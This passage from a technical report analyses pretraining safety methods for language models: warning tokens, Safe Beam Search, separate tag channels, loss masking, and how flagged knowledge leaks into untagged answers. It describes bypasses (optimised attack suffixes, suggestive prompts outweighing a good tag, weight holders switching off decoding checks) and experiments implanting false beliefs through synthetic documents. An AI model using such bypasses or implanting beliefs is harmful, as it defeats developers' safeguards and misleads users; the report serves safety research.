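| life jackets are under the seats | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Ordinary beam search would keep the first two. Safe Beam Search discards them and keeps the other two, even though they are less probable.

Because the rule is relative, the search discards half the candidates even when all of them are harmless, so it may reject the best wording of an innocent answer. If all of them are harmful, it still keeps the least harmful half. The method also works only if whoever runs the model applies it. A user with a copy of the weights can bypass the check by switching to ordinary sampling.

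### How much of the improvement comes from the tag

Maini and colleagues report that their full system reduced the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, from 38.8% to 8.4%. They measured this after fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens safety behaviour. After instruction tuning with safety examples but before the GSM8K fine-tuning, all the models, including the one pretrained on raw web text, carried out almost no harmful requests.

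The system combined the tag with several changes to the data. A language model rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks of what they described. It turned the worst passages, with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational texts about why such requests are wrong. The researchers added these one at a time:

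| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full system, with the warning token | about 8% |

More than half of the reduction had therefore happened before the tag was added. (The rise in the second row, where the model saw only safe text, is relevant to a separate question, whether a model needs harmful examples at all.) The last step, a substantial drop from 20% to about 8%, is the best available estimate of what the tag adds, but several things changed at that step. The instruction-tuning data for the tagged models also contained some tagged examples, and the lowest figure appears to depend on Safe Beam Search, so the tag may have helped mostly by making that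 search possible.

In a second experiment, the attack success rate was about 8% when the tag was used in pretraining and about 30% when it was used only in instruction tuning. This agrees with Korbak's finding that early tags work better than late ones. However, Maini and colleagues describe the second model as having had standard pretraining, so it may also have lacked the rewritten passages, refusals and moral education. If so, much of the difference could come from those.

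*Safety Pretraining* reports ablations, which remove or add one component at a time, but none trains a model on raw text with the tag as the only change. Such a model would show whether a warning token can make up for leaving harmful text in the corpus. A developer considering tagging as an easier replacement for filtering and rewriting would need that result.

Their tests of general ability have the same gap as Korbak's. Models trained on raw text averaged 42.8% over nine standard benchmarks, and those trained with the full set of data changes averaged 42.9%, but the published comparison has no row for the tag. The benchmarks cover subjects such as school science and common sense, so they don't measure what the models learned from harmful passages.

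### When in pretraining to begin

Tagging from the start does better than tagging at the end, but a developer could also begin partway through. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this with the data and model size from *Safety Pretraining* and a budget of 600 billion tokens. They trained models only on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the budget, then introduced the rewritten passages, refusals and tagged text, so the 100% model saw only safe text.

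The best starting point depended on how the developer generated text from the finished model:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with an optimised suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

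The suffix in the last row is a string of characters that an attack program repeatedly adjusts, using the model's gradients, until the model complies.

Sam and colleagues hypothesise that Safe Beam Search benefits from an early start because it relies on accurate warning probabilities, which the model then has more time to learn. For ordinary sampling, they suspect that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. The last row fits the first explanation poorly, since Safe Beam Search gave less protection against optimised suffixes with an early start than with a later one.

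Models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text and more refusals, so timing and quantity changed together. The researchers point out that the safest model was often not the one with the most safety data, so quantity alone can't explain the results. They generated several sets of answers from each model to estimate the random variation from sampling. This doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the pretraining, so the results give a developer little basis for choosing between 20% and 60%.

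An early start did not reduce general ability. The average benchmark score was 37.2% for the model that started at 0% and 36.1% for the one that saw only safe text. Scores on most individual tests barely differed, but on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the first model scored 12.7% and the second 6.0%. Sam and colleagues credit the quality of the rewritten text for the generally higher scores. The TriviaQA result suggests that the flagged pages contained ordinary facts, which a model could learn from the rewritten versions but not from a corpus that left those pages out.

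The researchers also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell safe text from harmful text using only the activations in the model's last layer. This let them distinguish the effect of the tags from that of the rewritten data. An early start without tags made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate, while using tags from the beginning made the separation much cleaner.

A clean separation between flagged and unflagged text helps control behaviour, because the model and its decoding software can use it to identify what to avoid. It is a drawback for a developer who wants the model to be ignorant of the flagged material. If the warning token marked manipulative text instead, the same training would probably give the model a sharper internal concept of manipulation, which a human-blind model should not have.

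### Moving the tags out of the text

In all these systems, the model reads the control tokens in the same stream as the user's text, so that text can counteract them, as the list of email addresses did. *Steerable by Design* describes a model with 3 billion weights that receives its tags through a separate channel. One network, the encoder, reads the tags, and a second network uses the encoder's output to write the text. The second network cannot alter that output, so nothing a user types changes what the encoder computes from a given set of tags.

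The researchers built the vocabulary of tags from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate and often interpretable parts. They grouped these features into 844 units with descriptions. During training, each short stretch of text came with a list of units present in it and units absent from it. They also spliced documents together, so that the preceding text was less useful for predicting what came next and the model had to rely more on its tags.

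They tested the result by steering models towards a chosen concept and then attacking with suffixes designed to remove it. In one attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the suffix. The new model kept 92% of its original concept score, while two stronger models steered only by a written instruction kept 26% and 19%. A model of similar size that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt kept 85%. A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in the new model and 21 of 47 in the fine-tuned one.

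Labelling the text took only 5% to 10% of the computing budget because the model trained on the same text nearly ten times. The researchers estimate that if the text were used only once, labelling would take about half as much computation as the training run itself. Korbak's two tokens, by contrast, need only a small classifier. The new model also scored slightly lower than the comparison model on MMLU (35.0% versus 38.6%), which the researchers attribute to the repeated data.

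The separate channel protects against people who can only type text. When researchers directly edited the model's internal activations, they weakened the channel's steering about as much as they weakened other methods. Anyone with the weights can make such edits, and can also set the tags to whatever they like.

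## What a tag-conditioned model contains

Users with the weights can choose the tags, so what a tagged model has learned to write under tags its developer never uses matters. Probability theory implies that a model that fits its training text exactly has learned the flagged text as fully as the rest. Real models don't fit their training text exactly, but the ways they differ from it don't always help the developer.

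### The loss under each tag

Suppose that in the flagged part of the ferry corpus, the words "Tell a nervous customer that" lead to "one seat is left" 60% of the time and to something else 40% of the time. If the model gives that continuation a probability of q after the bad token, its average loss at this point is

average loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is about 2.36 at q = 0.02, the value that suits ordinary text, and reaches its minimum of about 0.67 at q = 0.6. Training on flagged examples therefore moves q towards 0.6.

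The same holds for whole distributions. For all the text that carries tag c,

average loss = H(c) + D(c)

H(c) is the entropy of that text, the part of it that nobody could predict. D(c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's predictions and the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Adding up the tags gives

total loss = Σ over tags of (share of text with tag c) × [H(c) + D(c)]

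(A model that also has to predict the tags has an additional loss term for them.) Training can't change H, so the total is lowest when D(c) = 0 for every tag, including the bad one. Training therefore pushes the model to match the flagged distribution too, and no term in the sum favours a worse match.

A filtered page, by contrast, contributes no gradient. If 5% of a 100-billion-token corpus is flagged, a tagged model is trained to predict five billion tokens of flagged text, while a filtered model is trained only on whatever similar text the classifier missed.

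The tag may even help the model learn flagged text better than ordinary pretraining does, because without a tag the model has to infer what kind of text it is processing. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences from artificial grammars, some with tags identifying the grammar. Loss was substantially lower with the tags supplied at test time than without them. By the same reasoning, a tagged model given the bad token could predict flagged text better than a model trained on the same pages without labels.

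### Many sources in one set of weights

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on text that always began with a code for its source. Given the code for horror stories and the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream in it. Given the code for product reviews and the same words, it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and added a four-star rating. The same weights contained both distributions, and one token selected between them.

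The researchers could also run the model in reverse to find out which source best explained a piece of text:

p(source, given the text) ∝ p(text, given the source) × p(source)

A legal advice forum was the highest-ranked source for a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent. The same calculation with a good and a bad token would let a tagged model detect flagged text. This would be useful for moderation, but it would also indicate how much the model has learned about the text it is supposed to avoid.

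In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things that a trained language model like this one might be, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent with its own aims. They develop the possibility that it is a predictive model of the world. They compare data collection to a camera. The world produces text, and the camera (scraping, filtering and splitting into tokens) records some of it. On this view, the model infers what state of the world most likely produced the text in its prompt, then predicts what the camera would record next.

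In one example, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by naming "an AI writer" as the author. When the byline came at the top instead, the model filled in a human name. It seems to have inferred the likely author from the text it had just produced, though its instruction training may also have influenced the answer.

In a closely related view, the model is a simulator. It is a general rule for continuing text that can produce different authors and characters, much as one weather model can produce a storm or a calm day. Politeness is then a property of the author being simulated. If the corpus includes manipulative sales advice, a good tag makes the model simulate a different author, but the model can still simulate the manipulative one.

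In these terms, filtering changes the camera so that it no longer records the flagged source, while tagging leaves the camera unchanged and labels each picture. Hubinger and colleagues consider filtering all AI-written text out of a corpus so that the model never predicts an AI author. They hope the model would learn that its camera never records such text, even though other pages in the corpus discuss AI systems.

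They also identify two ways this could fail. If the filter misses any AI-written text, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data. A model might also predict a source it has never seen, because the remaining text implies that the source exists.

### A prompt with no tag

The mixture formula from the start of this report also shows how much an untagged prompt can raise the probability of flagged text. For example, a corpus might contain two million passages, of which 100,000 (5%) are flagged. If a prompt opens one in every 1,000 flagged passages and one in every 100,000 ordinary ones, a flagged passage is 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to open with it.

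The prompt then opens 100 flagged passages and 19 ordinary ones. A model that predicts the corpus correctly has to continue it as the flagged passages do in 100 cases out of 119, or 84%. As a formula,

weight on flagged text = (0.05 × 100) ÷ (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.84

A prompt equally common in both kinds of text would leave the weight on flagged text at 5%. Although flagged text is rare, a fairly suggestive prompt is enough to make it the main influence on the output.

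Longer prompts can provide even stronger evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same kind of average to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The examples indicate which of the many hidden concepts in the training data the text is following. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) also treats the training data as a mixture, and assumes that neighbouring passages are roughly independent once the mixture component is fixed. Under that assumption, the likelihood ratios of the examples multiply, so three examples that are each ten times as likely under flagged text make the whole prompt 1,000 times as likely, and the weight rises to 98%.

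The learning guarantees in that paper cover tasks that are components of the training mixture. Tagging keeps the flagged text as a component, so a few examples in the prompt can elicit it. Filtering removes that component, except for any text the classifier missed.

### A good tag and a prompt that contradicts it

If the developer puts a good token before the same prompt and the labels are perfect, the weight on flagged text falls from 84% to zero, so the model should continue the prompt the way the 19 ordinary passages do.

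Real labels contain mistakes, and a model that predicts its corpus well will learn how reliable they are. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model may treat a tag as one more observation that could be wrong. They recommend keeping tags as accurate as possible throughout training. They argue that a developer can still attach a false tag when using the model, provided the training data never contained one.

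Suppose the classifier misses 10% of the unwanted passages, so that these carry the good token, and never flags a harmless one. Unwanted text is still 5% of the corpus, and the mislabelled part is 0.5%. For the prompt that is 100 times likelier under unwanted text,

weight on unwanted text, given the good token = (0.005 × 100) ÷ (0.005 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

The table applies this to the ferry example, with "one seat is left" at 60% in unwanted text and 2% in ordinary text.

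| Tag | How much likelier the prompt is under unwanted text | Weight on unwanted text | Probability of "one seat is left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 84% | 51% |
| Good, with perfect labels | 100 times | 0% | 2% |
| Good, with 10% of unwanted text missed | 100 times | 34% | 22% |
| Good, with 10% of unwanted text missed | 1,000 times | 84% | 51% |
| Bad | Any | 100% | 60% |

With a 10% miss rate, the good token cuts the odds of unwanted text by a factor of ten, and a prompt that is ten times more suggestive cancels it exactly. (This assumes that the classifier misses passages at random. If it tends to miss passages that open with this very prompt, the good token does even less.)

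A prompt that contains an insult can be a harder case. A perfect classifier would have put a bad token in front of such text, so a good token followed by an insult would never occur in training. The probability of any continuation given that combination is therefore undefined, and the training objective doesn't determine what the model should do. The model might follow the token or the insult, depending on how it generalises.

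Korbak and colleagues tested this combination in their attacks. One of the most effective prompts against the model trained to avoid offensive language was an unfinished insult in quotation marks. The token mostly worked even against that prompt, but not against the list of email addresses.

### From the ideal model to a real one

All of this describes what the objective rewards. A finite model might learn something else, and Higuchi and colleagues found a case where it does. Their grammars had five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each level, which makes 32 grammars in total. A full tag gave the choice at all five levels, and a partial tag gave it at the first one or three. Half of the training sequences carried the tag and half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sequence without any tag and checked whether it could finish the sequence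 grammatically:

| Levels described by the tag in training | Correct after 5 tokens of prompt | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models with detailed tags failed completely or almost so on the shortest of these prompts, but caught up on longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, these classifiers did no better than chance on models with three-level or five-level tags. The researchers think that a model that often receives the tag gets worse at inferring it, but still learns what to write once it has the tag.

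The 84% in the worked example could be too high for a short prompt and a detailed set of tags. A lower figure would mean better behaviour without any loss of knowledge, because the model would only be failing to recognise the source, which a longer prompt or the tag itself would correct. Short untagged prompts would therefore be a misleading test. The effect may not arise with a single pair of good and bad tokens. The nearest equivalent in the experiment is the one-level tag, which made almost no difference at five tokens, although results for that model varied widely between runs.

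A model with too little capacity might also save space by not learning the flagged text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them on invented biographies. A model stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 100 appearances, useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, so a tag can evidently affect what a model uses its capacity for.

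But the researchers never told the model which text was useful. It learned to favour the marked text because doing so reduced its loss. A bad token is not an instruction to ignore the text that follows, and learning regular, repeated facts from that text also reduces the loss. A large model has plenty of room for them. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. A hundred thousand flagged facts at 50 bits each would need less than 0.04% of that. Capacity could matter for a small model or a very broad category, but a developer can't count on it to keep a narrow subject out of a large model.

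A model may learn little about a rare tag, because each tag counts in the total loss in proportion to its share of the text. This happens because the text itself is rare, and the model would have the same few examples without the tag. A small share of a large corpus can also still be a lot of text. For example, 0.01% of a 550-billion-token corpus is 55 million tokens.

A very common bad token has the opposite problem. In the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues, the bad token comes before about 95% of sentences, so supplying it only slightly raises the chance of an insult. A low rate of insults after the token would therefore be weak evidence that the model hadn't learned them, since a more specific prompt could still bring them out.

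Finally, the developer can block the tokens during generation, but blocking both leaves every sentence after the first untagged. The prose models that Korbak and colleagues trained learned to write such sentences only from the 1% left untagged in training. The researchers chose that 1% at random, so it contained the same mixture of good and bad text as the whole corpus. For an ideal model, blocking both tokens therefore brings back the untagged case, in which all the preceding text is evidence about what comes next. Blocking only the bad token avoids this, because the model can still produce good ones.

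A developer could delete the bad token from the vocabulary before releasing the model. Users could then no longer type it, but the rest of the network would be unchanged. A prompt 100 times more likely to appear in flagged text than in unflagged text would still raise the model's probability of producing flagged text by as much as before.

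## How knowledge from tagged text reaches untagged contexts

The probability argument in the previous section determines what an ideal model writes after a good token only where the corpus has good-tagged text to learn from. If a fact appears only on flagged pages, the training objective doesn't determine whether the model will state it in an untagged answer, so the outcome depends on how the network stores the fact.

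### One set of weights

A tag is one more input token, and the network processes it together with the rest of the text, using the same weights it uses for everything else. When the model predicts a word in a flagged passage badly, the gradient changes every weight that affected the prediction, including weights that also process untagged text. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the passage, so it does not reward storing a fact in a way that lets the model recall it only when the tag is present.

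A small invented model shows what follows. It gives each possible next word a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The score is the sum of entries from two adjustable tables:

score(word) = F(subject, word) + S(tag, word)

F is a fact store that all tags share, and S is an adjustment to the output that depends only on the tag. Suppose the manipulative pages describe 100 ferries, one page each, and no ordinary page mentions these ferries. Each manipulative page gives its ferry's departure time. There are ten possible times, and ten ferries leave at each. Every manipulative page ends with "hurry", and no ordinary page does.

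All 100 pages raise S(manipulative, hurry), but only one page raises the "hurry" entry in F for any given ferry. If the tables start at zero and the model trains on all the pages together, S(manipulative, hurry) gets 100/101 of the increase. The model doesn't use that entry with the ordinary tag, so "hurry" disappears.

The tag controls the style, but departure times can only go into F, which works under every tag. This is because the ten pages about nine o'clock ferries raise S(manipulative, nine), and the other 90 pages lower it by the same total amount. If the model picks the right time with 99% probability after the manipulative tag, it does so with the same probability after the ordinary tag, as long as ordinary pages don't favour particular times.

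A real network is more flexible than this and could store some facts separately for each tag. A third table, P(tag, subject, word), represents that. Only the sum of the tables affects the prediction, so the loss on the flagged pages is the same whether a departure time is stored in F or in P. Each gradient step changes both tables by the same amount, so half of the fact's score ends up in each. If the model gives the departure time a probability of 99% after the manipulative tag, it gives it 77% after the ordinary one, compared with 10% for a guess.

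Keeping the fact out of ordinary answers would take something that pushes against F. Ordinary pages giving a different time for the same ferry would do that, but pages that never mention the ferry do not. (Gradient routing supplies the separation deliberately.)

### Training on documents labelled as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether labelling false text stops a model from absorbing it. They implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, usually one claim at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the combined set. The false documents averaged about 500 tokens, so about 20 million tokens supported each claim.

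The main experiments used 24 claims of four kinds: events after the model's training data ended, conceivable but false events from before then, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and egregious errors (gravity follows an inverse cube law). The researchers judged how deeply a model believed a claim by whether it used the claim in related tasks such as writing code or estimating costs, whether it held to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim like true statements. The fine-tuned models used most of the claims and usually defended them against a second model that argued the opposite. Simple probes of the activations classified most of the claims as true, though stricter probes could still distinguish all but the most plausible ones from real knowledge. Belief in the egregious claims was more fragile.

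The researchers then labelled the training text in several ways and tested the models without the labels:

| Label on the training text | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Lower for egregious claims only |
| The same sentence, plus a summary of the false account and a list of its errors | Lower for egregious claims only |
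| A statement that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A warning in a training conversation instead of a document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| An instruction to pretend, at the top of a document | No belief in egregious claims, and less belief in others on a test that compared the true and false accounts |
| An instruction to pretend, in the system prompt of a conversation | No belief in any kind of claim |

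(A system prompt is a block of instructions that comes before a conversation.)

When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily pointed to the disclaimer, but training on those documents changed their later answers. This fits the shared-weights account, in which the label helps predict the document but doesn't stop the gradient from changing weights that the model also uses in other contexts.

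Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend worked because the updates went into a part of the network that handles role-play, leaving the part that gives truthful answers alone. The instruction itself seems to matter, and so does the conversational format. A simpler explanation would be that the model had little left to learn because it could copy the whole false account from the system prompt, but the longer disclaimer also summarised that account and gave no protection for plausible claims. Inoculation prompting relies on an effect similar to that of the instruction to pretend.

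In another of their experiments, models fine-tuned on the false documents alone tended to mention the implanted subject in answers to unrelated questions. One model, trained on a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Putting a short, neutral prefix before each false document, with no loss calculated on the prefix, and also training on the ordinary web pages greatly reduced these stray mentions, but belief in the claims stayed strong. A developer who checked only whether the subject came up unprompted would have wrongly concluded that the tag had kept the false belief out of untagged contexts.

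These results come from fine-tuning a finished model on thousands of documents about one claim, which is far more concentrated than flagged text in a pretraining corpus. But the model needed only 2,000 to 10,000 documents to learn most claims. That is 1 to 5 million tokens, or less than 0.001% of a corpus the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The claims were also false, so the model often had to overwrite something it had already learned. True information in flagged text would be easier to learn.

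### Tags with a track record

The disclaimers were new to the model, whereas a control token used throughout pretraining would have a long track record of indicating what kind of text follows. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that such a track record modestly affects later learning.

Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions linking each alias to a person and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as tags. One tag appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other only on definitions that didn't. The model was then fine-tuned on tagged definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers to show which were right.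 Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, and it appeared only in models with at least a billion weights. In one test, models were asked directly which person an alias referred to. They did better when the alias had been defined with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. A learned tag can evidently change how much a model learns from a text, but not entirely predictably.

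The model also learned some of the false definitions tagged as unreliable, even though the training answers contradicted them. In the first round, it answered questions about aliases with unreliable definitions slightly less accurately than questions about aliases with no definition.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the model's activations from when it answered a question about an alias, to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probe failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. With the standard order, then, the model probably wasn't recalling the tag to decide whether to trust the definition. This is a problem for developers who hope a model will remember where it learned a fact.

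In Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments, adding a token before useful text helped even more when each useful fact appeared 300 times instead of 100. At 300 appearances, the model with the token stored as much useful knowledge as a model trained on each fact 100 times without junk, while the model without the token stored about a third as much. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm even without a token, so the damage seems to come from many new facts competing to be learned.

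A simple tag may make less difference with real web pages. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels, such as web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, let a model reach the performance of a 100-billion-token run after 60 billion tokens. In the same study, coarse labels made no noticeable difference, and a tag that only marks text as good or bad is about as coarse as possible.

### When a fact stays behind its tag

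Under some conditions, a model keeps tagged facts out of its untagged answers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model to treat any statement in a special tag as true and otherwise behave normally. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, and put a tag stating the relevant false fact before each document.

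The method also worked on facts the model had never trained on. On simple questions, the model treated a new tagged fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

The researchers chose the learning rate by checking for leakage. They tried three rates, the second twice and the third four times the lowest. Within 64 steps, all three produced the same level of belief in the false facts when the tag was present. Without the tag, belief stayed at its original level at the lowest rate but rose at both higher rates. Testing with the tag alone would not have distinguished the three runs, much as it would not distinguish different splits between F and P.

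This was an easier case than ordinary tagging, because the tag contained the fact. The prompt already stated "Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared", so the model had less need to store it. A control token that means "manipulative" or "virology" contains none of the content of the text that follows, so the model has to learn that content in its weights. A low learning rate might reduce leakage with control tokens too, but this experiment doesn't test that.

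The language of a text works rather like a tag on its facts. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, typically with about 2 million weights, on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages that used different words for everything except names, places and dates. The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, and between 40% and 100% in the other language, depending on the training data.

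Two properties of the data made a model more likely to store facts separately for each language. The first was how well the language predicted the content, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. The researchers added new facts to the training data, either evening out how often each answer appeared in each language or exaggerating the difference. Recall across languages was consistently worst with the exaggerated data. The second property was how easily the model could identify the language. Recall improved when the model read text as single characters, so it needed many of them to identify the language. The separation began early in training, before the model had learned the facts, and training for ten times as long didn't remove it.

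A control token is very easy to recognise, and a token for a subject such as virology also predicts a good deal about the content, so a subject tag could separate facts better than the shared-weights argument suggests. But the artificial languages differed in nearly every word, whereas tagged and untagged pages in one language use the same words. An untagged question about a virus therefore contains many of the cues that the model learned alongside the tagged fact. Large models already trained on several languages also seem to share facts more readily. When Slocum and colleagues translated their questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, the models' answers reflected the implanted claims as strongly as in English, although all the false documents were in English.

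Even complete separation would not remove the knowledge. The small models that failed in the other language still recalled almost every fact in the original language, just as a tagged model would still recall what it learned from tagged text when given the bad token.

### Source addresses and an untagged final phase

Metadata conditioning is designed to make knowledge from tagged text available without the tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, and calculated the loss only on the text. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they trained on documents without the domains.

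They tested models with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens, on ten standard benchmarks without giving an address:

| Training | Average score | ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7% | 42.7% |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| A random 90% of text with addresses | 56.4% | 43.1% |
| Addresses for 90%, then none | 56.7% | 44.1% |

The second row shows that a tag can restrict access to what a model has learned. A model that always had an address in training did much worse without one. The grammar models of Higuchi and colleagues failed similarly on short untagged prompts. The last row shows that this restriction is easy to remove. A final phase of 16 billion tokens brought the model level with one trained on 240 billion tokens without addresses. The model probably already had most of the relevant knowledge and mainly learned to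 use it without the address.

If a developer tags flagged text, knowledge that had seemed confined to tagged contexts could therefore appear in untagged ones after later training without tags. The cooldown used the same kinds of documents as the rest of training, so it doesn't show whether untagged text with no flagged material would have the same effect.

The addresses didn't need to be meaningful to help. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. They think the addresses help by grouping related documents. Developers have since used this kind of labelling at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model that trained on text preceded by labels for its type, language, subject and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict these labels.

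After the cooldown, an address could still steer the model's output. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 samples and scored them with Detoxify, the classifier Korbak's team had used. The model was several times less likely to produce toxic text when it started from the Wikipedia address than when it started from nothing. The address also lowered toxicity in a model trained without addresses, though by less, so part of the effect comes from what a model learns about Wikipedia from ordinary text.

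### Which content a tag separates

The same model shows how differently style and knowledge respond. Gao and colleagues gave it the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and tested it on four sets of questions about science and common sense. Its scores were only 0.6 to 2.9 points lower than with no address. The address of a trivia site raised them by 1.1 to 6.2 points. Most of what the model knew was available under either address. (The corpus had already passed a quality filter, so it may have contained little text from the forum, and the researchers trained only one model.)

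A tag works best where untagged text gives the model something else to write. Ordinary pages contain many examples of writing without insults, so a model that has learned to reserve insults for the bad token has plenty of alternatives. The same is true of tone, format and choice of subject. Similarly, the neutral prefix in *Believe It or Not* reduced unprompted mentions because the ordinary web pages in the mix gave the model examples of text about other things.

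Models also partly separate claims that conflict with everything else they have learned from the rest of their knowledge, which would explain why the disclaimers helped only with egregious errors. When the conflict was milder, the models still absorbed false accounts of events that their original training data had described correctly. Tagging during pretraining might work better, because the correct accounts would keep appearing in untagged text alongside the false ones.

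Tagging does least to keep true facts that appear only in flagged text out of untagged contexts, because no ordinary page contradicts them. It probably does no better with general skills and concepts, since a model that learns from flagged pages how fear of missing out affects a buyer can use that in any text about buyers. These two kinds of knowledge make up most of what the developer of a human-blind model wants to exclude. Ordinary writing rarely contradicts an accurate account of how people behave, and having such an account helps a model predict much of that writing.

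## Masking or deleting flagged tokens

Tagging leaves true facts and general concepts available in untagged contexts, so a developer who wants them gone has to stop the model from learning them. Loss masking and token deletion are meant to do this without discarding the rest of the page. With both methods, the model isn't trained to predict flagged tokens. Deletion also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

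### The masked loss on one sentence

Let mᵢ be 1 if token i is flagged and 0 if it isn't. The loss for a passage becomes

masked loss = Σ over tokens of (1 − mᵢ) × [−log p(xᵢ, given x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

With masking, a flagged token adds nothing to the sum, but it remains in the context for every later term. Deletion uses the same formula but replaces the flagged tokens with placeholders.

Suppose a classifier flags only the words "one seat is left" in the sentence "Tell a nervous customer that one seat is left and he will pay double". In the table, each word is one token and the probabilities are invented. The table omits the first five words, which contribute the same whether the flagged words are masked or deleted.

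| Word | Flagged | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | Yes | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 |
| seat | Yes | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| is | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| left | Yes | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 |
| and | No | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| he | No | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| will | No | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| pay | No | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| double | No | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | | | 16.1 | 8.3 |

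Under masking, the model isn't trained to write "one seat is left" here. This can be enough to stop it from reproducing a passage. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on company emails after adding the same invented signature to 100 of them. When prompted with the signer's name, the model trained without masking completed the signature in all 100 samples, while the model trained with masking completed it in none. Signatures suit masking well because they usually come at the end of an email, where little later text depends on them.

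### What a model learns from tokens it only reads

In the ferry sentence, later text depends on the flagged words. The word "double" has the highest loss of the unflagged words, and the best clue to it is that a nervous buyer who believes one seat is left will pay more. If the model learns this and raises the probability of "double" to 0.20, the loss on that word falls from 3.00 to 1.61. The gradient for "double" also changes the weights that process "one seat is left". The model therefore learns to represent the flagged words, including their effect on a buyer, without being trained to write them.

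Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about 10% of the words in a corpus with wrong but plausible ones, then measured how much worse the trained models predicted clean text. Masking the loss on exactly those words recovered none of the damage. Keeping the loss and adding a learned "unreliable" mark to each wrong word in the input recovered about 40%. With this kind of error, most of the harm came from using the wrong words as context, which masking the loss doesn't prevent.

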